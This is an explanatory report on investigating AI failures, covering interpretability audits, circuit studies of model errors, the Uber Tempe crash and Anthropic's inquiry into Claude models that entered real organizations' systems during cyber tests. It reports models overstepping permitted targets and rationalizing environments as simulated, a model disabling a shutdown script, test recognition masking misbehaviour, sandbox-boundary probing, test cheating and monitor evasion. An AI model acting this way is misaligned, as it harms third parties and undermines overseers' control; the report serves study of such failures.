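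Investigators often failed to use helpful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competition problems, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one, which matches the results for people looking at X-rays.

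A newer tool, described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, uses one copy of Claude to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) reports that investigators using this tool succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts in one auditing game. That is four to five times the rate of the baselines, but most attempts still failed.

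Such tests also depend on the model actually showing the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so if an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

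### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes from the training that plants them are concentrated in a single main direction of the weights. Planted behaviours can also leave a trace unrelated to the prompt. For instance, if a model has been trained to conceal a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation.

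In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the language model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such edits, including some that did not change the behaviour. They then asked another model to predict the effect of each edit, with or without a tool for reading the first model's internal activity.

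None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours. The result was the same with predictors from three companies. The tools usually detected both the feature and the behaviour but almost never the link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the sentence-writing tool's output stated the cause outright in only 0.6 percent of cases.

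Defenders of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the sentence-writing tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

The study covers only tools that read activations, and the researchers suggest that finding the link may require access to the model's weights or circuits. It also covers only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain. An investigator can study these without the tools by running the edits, which costs about one or two dollars per investigation. The tools matter more for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized a test without saying so, but nobody can yet check whether the tools answer those questions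 correctly.

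## Tracing an error through a model's internal computation

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested usually detected both the feature behind a strange answer and the answer itself, but almost never the link between them. Other researchers look for that link by following the computation through the network, component by component. They can show that a network contains certain information, and sometimes that this information caused a particular error. It is harder to show that a change inside the network would repair such errors.

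### From activations to circuits

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in every layer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers with 3,584 activations each, so it produces about 100,000 activations for a single token.

A probe is the simplest way to find out what these numbers contain. As in the first steps of TCAV, the engineer trains a simple classifier to predict the labels of inputs from one layer's activations. If the classifier also does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the labels in an easily readable form.

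A probe can only look for something that the engineer has labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for patterns without labels. It is a second, smaller network that converts the activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets how hard training pushes the features toward zero. People then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label. The rebuilt activations are never exact. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a position statement by the AI lab's interpretability team, calls the remaining error significant and sees no sign of it going away.

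Probes and autoencoders only observe the network. To learn whether an activation affects the output, researchers have to change it. In *steering*, they add a direction to the activations, or hold a feature at a chosen value, and see what the model writes. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the output changes, those activations affect it. *Path patching* copies only what one component passes to another, so it can also show the route by which the effect travels.

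A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. They test it by ablating everything else and checking whether the circuit alone behaves like the full model. *Mean ablation* replaces the value of each ablated part with its average over other prompts, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the value from one other prompt.

Tests that disable one component of a model can mislead because of *self-repair*. Other components may compensate for the loss, so an important component can appear to have no effect.

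### Four claims about an error

The toy knee classifier shows how much these tests differ in what they establish. Suppose one of its layers produces three numbers: a for a lesion, b for the hospital's tag, and c for the make of scanner. The output is still 0.2a + 0.7b + 0.1ab, so nothing after this layer uses c. The classifier reports arthritis when the output is above 0.5. The misread film has a lesion and a tag, so the output is 1.

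| Claim | Test | Result in the toy classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Train a probe | A probe reads the scanner make perfectly, though it has no effect on the output |
| The model uses it | Replace it and see whether the output moves | Removing the lesion lowers the output from 1 to 0.7 |
| It caused this error | Replace it and see whether the wrong answer goes away | Without the lesion, the answer is still arthritis. Without the tag, the output is 0.2 and the answer is correct |
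| Changing it repairs the error | Make the change on many inputs, and count errors fixed and correct answers lost | Setting b to zero on every film fixes this error, but the output never exceeds 0.2, so the classifier misses every arthritic knee |

An engineer could use patching to correctly identify the tag as the cause of the error, yet still ruin the classifier by acting on that cause directly. The network never learned to give the lesion enough weight, so it needs retraining on better films.

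### A signal for familiar names

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) offers a mechanistic explanation of a common error, the invented answer. The researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead the model to decline questions by default, and other features, for familiar people and things, that suppress this refusal. A familiar name can switch off the refusal even when the model has little other information about the person, and the model then makes something up. To test this, the researchers turned on the familiarity features for a person unfamiliar to the model, and it invented an answer about them.

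Google DeepMind describes a separate project that found similar features with a sparse autoencoder. Steering with these features in one direction made models invent answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", and steering in the other direction made them say "I don't know" to simple questions.

These experiments are good evidence that models use the signal and that it can produce this kind of error. They don't show how many of the answers models invent in ordinary use come from it. To find out, researchers would have to collect such answers, weaken the signal in each case, and count how often the model then declines to answer. They would also need to count the correct answers the model stops giving.

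### Circuits that leave out the errors

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it matches the model on average. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes.

The main test was a well-studied task called *indirect object identification*. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara. The network, GPT-2 small, has 144 attention heads, units that copy information from one token to another. A circuit that researchers published in 2023 uses 26 of them. Some of these heads register that Courtney appears twice. *Inhibition heads* use this information to steer later heads, called *name movers*, away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the other name to the output. The circuit also includes backup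 name movers, which do the copying when researchers disable the main ones.

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues scored the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 prompts that the model got right. They tested the published circuit, which people had worked out by hand, and circuits from three automated methods. Under mean ablation, the four reproduced 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the model's correct choices but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors:

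| Circuit | Size | Errors reproduced | Gap to correct choices (points) | Gap after matching for close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 15.2% | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 11.8% | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 41.7% | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 11.4% | 86.9 | 81.9 |

The usual measure didn't reveal how poorly the circuits reproduced GPT-2's errors. The manual circuit scored 0.956 on it, where 1 means a match with the full model. Errors are also so rare that the circuit agreed with the model on nearly 99 percent of all prompts. Each prompt has only two names to choose from, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer. The circuits had mostly captured how GPT-2 reaches correct answers. This can't be because the search favored correct answers, since the three automated methods looked for circuits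 that match the model's whole output, right or wrong.

The last column addresses another possible explanation, which is that errors may be close calls more often than correct answers are. If a model scores the wrong name only slightly higher than the right one, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with correct answers that the model chose by a similar margin. On the names task, a gap remained for every circuit and every kind of ablation they tried.

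On some other tasks, much of the gap between correct answers and errors disappeared. One circuit for multiple-choice science questions kept 2 percent of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B and reproduced 80.0 percent of the correct answers. But it reproduced only 46.7 percent of the correct answers that were as close a call as the errors, compared with 54.9 percent of the errors themselves. A circuit for a small model that completes Python documentation also reproduced slightly more of the errors (69.4 percent) than of the correct answers (65.6 percent). So circuits don't always leave out errors, but an average score doesn't show whether a particular circuit does.

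The result also depends on the choice of ablation, so a report that covers only one setting leaves out a large part of it. Under resample ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6 percent of the errors on the names task and 91.2 percent of the correct choices.

### Putting the missing heads back

When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in one automated search, the resulting circuit still reproduced only 37.0 percent of them, up from 9.3 percent. Its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

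They had more success by searching for what the manual circuit had left out. From 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, they selected 63. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2 percent. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent, and by 0.85 percentage points in a further check on 5,200 prompts.

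A circuit can reproduce more of the model's errors just by making more errors overall, so the researchers ran two controls. They pushed the manual circuit toward the repeated name until it lost as many correct answers as the extended circuit, and it reproduced only 20.4 percent of the errors. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3 percent.

The researchers then traced how the added heads produce the 137 newly reproduced errors. In the example, where GPT-2 answers Courtney, the added heads bring in information about the object, the bone, which changes the signal from the inhibition heads. When the researchers copied only this changed signal into the manual circuit, that circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. When they kept the prompt but replaced the object information inside the extended circuit with that of a snack, the extended circuit gave the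 right name on 107 of the 137. Holding the inhibition heads' output fixed removed the correction on 68 of those 107. A second route, through early heads that alter how the network represents the correct name, reproduced 35 errors.

The researchers tested prompt by prompt, and their evidence comes close to establishing the third claim in the table, that a piece of information caused a particular error. However, the snack test changed the extended circuit, not the full network, and that circuit still misses a quarter of the errors. The researchers also don't know which property of a bone matters. Editing the prompt would have been enough to show that the object matters, but patching also reveals the route through the inhibition heads, which an engineer would need to know to change the network itself.

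The fuller explanation is also larger, with 89 parts to the manual circuit's 26, for a task with two possible answers in a network that is tiny by current standards. A safety case that cites a circuit to explain a model's failures should report separately how well the circuit reproduces the model's errors, along with the circuit's size and the kind of ablation used. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, since a circuit might reach the same wrong answer by a different mechanism.

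### Trying to repair missed emergencies

A hospital may care less about how a model reaches an answer than about whether it can get the answer right. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage, where a model has to recognize which patients need urgent help. A doctor wrote 200 of their 400 cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three doctors judged 144 of the cases to be hazardous.

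Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent), yet a probe on one of its later layers separated hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.982. The information seemed to be inside the model, so the researchers tried four ways of getting it into the answer. One of these used another model, Steerling-8B, which is a concept-bottleneck language model with 33,732 medical concepts that a user can adjust.

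| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero (control) | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Qwen, steering vector at high strength | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

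The Steerling result seems to come from disturbing the model rather than repairing the error. Turning off the hazard concepts fixed some misses, even though it should have made the model less likely to notice danger, and turning off random concepts fixed more. The steering vector did best, fixing about a quarter of the misses and losing few detections. But the researchers computed it from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so it might do worse on new patients. At a tenth of the strength used for that result, it fixed 5 misses, while a random direction fixed 7.

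Basu and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that there may be fundamental limits to correcting a model by changing its internal activations while it runs. The models they tested have only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their patching and steering-vector methods are nearly the same, because both push activations at neighbouring layers from the average for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones.

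The autoencoder had little chance of working. The researchers trained it on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. They then picked the features most strongly associated with hazards, but a feature can be associated with hazards without affecting the answer, like the scanner make in the toy classifier. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering it will change behaviour. Choosing features by those connections would have been a better test.

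Part of the probe's AUC of 0.982 may come from distinguishing who wrote each case. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. A probe that could only tell the doctor's writing from patients' messages would have an AUC of about 0.83, so authorship can't account for the whole score. Testing the probe separately on the doctor's cases and on the patients' messages would show how much authorship contributes.

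Basu and colleagues also report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. They calculated it by subtracting the share of hazards the model flagged, 45 percent, from the probe's AUC of 98 percent, but the two numbers measure different things. A model could flag every hazard by calling every case urgent, whereas AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. A better comparison would set the probe's false-alarm rate to match the model's, about 16 percent, and count how many hazards each detects. The program that counted flags searched replies for emergency words, so it may also have missed warnings phrased differently.

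With these corrections the gap would probably be smaller, but I would not expect it to vanish.

The study also tests only whether the information is present and whether a change repairs the answer. It does not establish whether Qwen normally uses the information the probe reads, so the reason the repairs failed is unknown.

### How much understanding is enough

Results like these have divided researchers over how fully they need to understand a network. For years, many hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had dropped this as its main goal over the previous year. It now picks a concrete problem, tries the simplest methods first, and judges its progress by whether it solves the problem.

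Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a vector for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. They had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders, after years of investment, did no better than this simple vector.

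In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and saw, without needing to examine its activations, that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of understanding the mechanism. It argues that this understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. The DeepMind team considers such work one bet among several and wants to judge it by the same practical tests.

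The circuit-error study partly supports each side. The manual circuit had passed the usual tests for years while missing most of the model's errors, which supports DeepMind's view that researchers easily fool themselves without a concrete task. But the added heads explained specific wrong answers in more detail than a prompt edit could have. The method is hard to scale, since explaining one short sentence took 89 parts.

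Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including in real incidents, and monitoring models' internal activity.

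Part of the reason is that reading a model's written reasoning, which was enough in the Gemini case, may stop being enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, simple methods will fail more often, and researchers will have more reason to examine a model's internal computation, even if they don't care about understanding it fully.

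Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that turn activations into text, though its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training does not directly reward these descriptions for being faithful. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, one of these tools indicated that the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked the finding with other methods.

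Monitoring a model requires less from interpretability than repairing it. A monitor can work as long as the probe reads the relevant information reliably, whether or not the model uses that information. Using the probe from the triage study, a hospital could leave Qwen's answers alone and send every case the probe flags to a nurse. It would first have to test the probe on its own patients' messages, because the study's real messages contained only 12 hazards.

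## Investigating a failure after it has happened

After an accident, investigators have to explain one event well enough to prevent similar ones, whereas a hospital can send every case that a probe flags to a nurse without knowing why Qwen missed the emergency. The model may be only part of the explanation for an accident. The software that acts on the model's output, the people supervising it, or the instructions they gave it may also have contributed.

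### From records to causes

Investigators first save the records, the exact version of the model and its settings, before anyone overwrites or updates them. For an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, the records include the instructions, every action and the reasoning it wrote along the way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out this reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also wants investigators to establish the conditions of an incident and which safeguards were active.

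Next, investigators put the events in order and list the possible causes, which should include benign ones. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model knowingly worked against its developers, and that researchers who looked into such actions have mostly found benign explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, disabled a shutdown script because its instructions conflicted.

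To choose among the remaining causes, investigators rerun the event with one thing changed. If they change two things and the failure disappears, they can't tell which one mattered.

Investigators also need to separate the trigger from the conditions that let it cause harm. In the knee example, a tagged film of a healthy knee triggers the wrong diagnosis. The conditions include training films in which the tag was correlated with arthritis, and a clinic that books surgery without a radiologist looking at the film. Changing the clinic's procedure would prevent needless operations, whatever triggered the wrong diagnosis.

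### Stage sensitivity

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives the rerun a formal definition. A language model's answer passes through several stages. Software splits the prompt into tokens, the network scores the possible next tokens, a selection rule picks one, and that token joins the text that the network reads next. A researcher alters one stage, j, lets the rest run as usual, and calculates

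Δⱼ = (error rate without the change) − (error rate with the change)

The system is *sensitive* to the change if Δⱼ is not zero, and a positive value means fewer errors. If the selection rule involves chance, the researcher has to average over repeated runs.

In a hypothetical example, a model miscounts the letters in 40 of 100 words. Splitting the words into different tokens reduces the errors to 15, so Δ is 0.25. In a separate test, adding a correct spelling to the model's written reasoning reduces them to 10, so Δ is 0.30. The two values add up to 0.55, more than the error rate of 0.40, so they can't be the shares of errors due to each cause. At least 15 of the errors are fixed by either change alone.

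A positive value therefore doesn't prove that a stage is the single root cause. Boman's reason is that stages interact, and changing an early one also changes everything after it. A change can also make up for a fault somewhere else, as a radiologist's check makes up for a bad classifier. A value of zero doesn't prove that a stage is faultless either. The change may have caused as many errors as it fixed, or two faults may each be enough to cause the failure, so removing only one makes no difference.

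Boman reports no experiments, but two investigations of real failures show how the idea works in practice.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, rebuilt the last seconds from data that Uber supplied. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the system labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go:

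| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Not moving, partly in the car's path |

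Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions and predicted its path from the new label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay still. So the software treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, none heading into the car's path. Even the label "pedestrian" might not have helped at once, because away from a crosswalk the software could predict a pedestrian's path only from observed speed, and only while the label stayed the same.

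Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software first labelled the woman a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, so the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly then.

According to Smart Cities Dive, the system recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back any planned braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and in such cases the design called for a warning and a gradual slowdown instead of hard braking. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation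 Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the driver braked only after the impact.

The system had reported no sensor failures, and the investigators also ruled out the car's mechanical condition and driver fatigue or intoxication as factors. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. The contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

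The board named the driver as the cause, which may surprise readers of the log. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but software that kept track of the woman's movement might have done the same. In Boman's terms, the outcome was probably sensitive to several changes, and the log alone isn't enough to determine which of them should be called the cause.

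Nobody could repeat the crash with only one thing changed. Uber told the board that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own claim, and it does not show which change mattered, because Uber had changed many things by then.

Investigators used the log, without examining the inside of any neural network, to find out why the car did not brake in time, but they could not tell from it why the labels kept changing. An engineer who wanted to fix the labels would need the methods described in the earlier sections. However, software that keeps an object's past positions limits the harm from changing labels whatever causes them, and Uber changed its software to do this after the crash.

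### Models that entered real systems

Investigators of a language model can restart the same system just before the failure as often as they like, which the NTSB couldn't do. Anthropic did this in 2026, after its first explanation proved too simple.

The company had been testing how well its Claude models could attack computer systems. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and secret information to find on a target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In four incidents, involving four models and seven test runs, Claude entered the systems of real organizations.

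Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the three incidents known by then and relied on the models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5, for example, wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. Anthropic took such statements as evidence of what the models believed. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an *alignment failure*, in which the model's own conduct departs from what its developers intended.

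Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, attributed the incidents partly to the models' conduct, but left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their environment was real. On 9 September, Anthropic revised the July account to describe two faults: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

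### Checking the models' own accounts

In one test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified each piece of evidence from the incident separately as coming from a real or a simulated system. They classified 79 percent of the pieces as real. During the incident, only 1 percent of the model's actions came with reasoning that clearly treated the system as real. In a similar test on an unreleased research model, the figures were 66 percent for the fresh copies and 31 percent for the original reasoning.

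These results show that the models could recognize the evidence. They are weaker proof of bias, because the test changed more than one thing. The fresh copies were asked a direct question and had not seen the earlier context, in which the prompt wrongly ruled out internet access. A model that trusted that prompt would have read the evidence differently even without bias.

The investigators also stopped the transcripts at many points, inserted a question and recorded the answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, up to about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15 percent within the next 200 actions and was near zero when the model carried out the plan. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when told its answers would stay private, in 27 percent of answers compared with 13 percent ordinarily. When it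 admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it then said it was certain that everything was simulated in 56 percent of cases, and stopped or scaled back in 7 percent.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different explanation. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, it answered every time that the authorization did not cover them. That answer may be no more reliable than the first, since a model may agree with whatever a pointed question implies.

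Investigators need to explain a model's account of its reasons just as they explain its other outputs. The account can also mislead safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when the investigators removed that reasoning.

### Rerunning the transcripts with edits

The most informative method was *resampling*. The investigators cut a transcript just before a decision, edited one thing, let the model continue many times and recorded what it did each time. The table shows how often the models took the action in question. Each row uses a different measure, so the two figures in a row can be compared only with each other.

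| Model | Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system is real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, placed last | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | Same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | 94.5% | 100% |
| Research model | Statement that the target is real, added to its reasoning | 94.5% | 0% |
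| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | 69% | 23% |

The figures for Opus 4.7 count any contact with the real company's system, even if the model only read pages or data. After the notice, nearly all the remaining contact was reading, and a firmer note in the prompt stopped the contact altogether. The model's behavior depended on whether it had permission and hardly at all on whether the target was real.

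According to the July account, Mythos 5 went ahead because it took its surroundings for a simulation. If so, signs that they were real should have made it act less often. That prediction failed at one decision point, where such signs raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it acted just as often. A weaker version of the account still fits the evidence, because the model always dropped its original plan when a line stated outright that the system was on the public internet, although in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Stopping only when no doubt remains fits Anthropic's description of recklessness.

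Mythos 5 also obeyed reminders less often when more of its own recent activity came between the reminder and the decision. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

Resampling also weakened the July report's most encouraging finding, that the research model had recognized a real company and stopped without prompting. When the investigators restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns, and a single transcript could not have shown that the original outcome was so unusual.

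The research model could no longer finish its task because its target had shut down partway through the test. When an edit to the instructions gave the model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it always ended the task within four turns of losing the target. Engineers can easily change whether the instructions include this option.

These reruns have limits. The edited transcripts still contain the model's earlier misconduct, which the model may continue, and another model had to invent the replies from outside systems. Language models also did much of the counting, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

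### Weak evidence from inside the models

Anthropic also read the models' activations with two tools: the sentence-writing tool described earlier, and one that measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the first tool's output indicated that the environment was real. With the second tool, Anthropic found activations linked to words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, slightly more than the 8.2 percent in comparable text.

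The company calls this evidence inconclusive on its own. The sentence-writing tool can produce false descriptions, and single-word scores are hard to interpret. In 4 percent of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the tool described the model as rationalizing. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have described the text. Even an accurate description would show only that the information was present, not that it affected what the model did.

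### Looking for a root cause

To find out how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built simulated tests in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are uncertain because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and the models' statements that the environment was fake were correct.

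The July report cautiously suggested that more advanced models respond better. These tests don't support a steady trend, since the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21 and 22 percent. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for a root cause and found no single one. Milder biased reasoning appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done, and it now thinks this probably contributed. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on that scale and still took far fewer harmful actions, so biased reasoning alone can't explain the difference.

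Anthropic had also deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that could be passed by cheating. In one test, that model attacked a simulated outside company in 38 percent of runs, while none of the released models, including Mythos 5, did so. This shows that such training can produce severe misconduct, but not that it caused these incidents.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the four incidents to a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than to separate model failures, because they all happened in tests built by the same partner. The open connection was a necessary condition, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the open connection doesn't explain why models differed so much in the same simulated test.

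A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is also evidence against blaming the partner alone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of its own tests, with internet access deliberately enabled. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Most came from one sustained line of activity, so the count is a poor guide to how often the model behaves this way. Some prompts had wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but in other runs the agent acted outside its permitted scope even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

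The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates, whereas Anthropic and AISI were examining their own tests. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI also plans a review by METR. Anthropic's September report does not cover the AISI incident, which Anthropic said it would also assess.

### What a good explanation predicts

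Any explanation that investigators write after a failure will fit that failure. A good explanation also predicts which changes would have prevented it and which would have made no difference. The July account predicted this incorrectly for Mythos 5, and the only way to find out was to run the edited transcripts.

An explanation of a failure should also predict failures in cases investigators have not yet examined. The explanation of the Tempe crash implies that the car would have misjudged other things crossing the road, such as a person pushing a shopping trolley, if the labels it gave them kept changing. Engineers could check this on a closed track. If recklessness explains Mythos 5's conduct, the model should also overstep limits outside cybersecurity. Anthropic tested this with simulated coding tasks that no model could finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment.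 Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs, but Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70 percent, so an explanation that applies only to Mythos 5 would be too narrow.

Finally, the explanation should include how often the failure will recur and under what conditions. Anthropic's tests before release had never combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such tests, but the failure rates they measure will help predict failures in use only if someone also finds out how often those conditions arise there.

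## Detecting in use that a model should not be trusted

A run-time monitor watches a system in use and signals when people should not trust its output, usually before anyone knows the right answer. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications on the subject. They note that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers watch for *drift*, a change in the inputs or in the mix of predictions, as a stand-in for measuring accuracy.

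Suppose the knee classifier labelled 30 percent of films arthritic last month and 45 percent this month. A new scanner may be causing errors, or the hospital may have opened a clinic for older patients, on whom the classifier is as accurate as ever. Drift also shows up only over many films, so a monitor has to assess each film separately to stop a single wrong diagnosis.

### What a monitor can look at

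The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigns to its answer. The monitor raises an alarm when this probability falls below a threshold.

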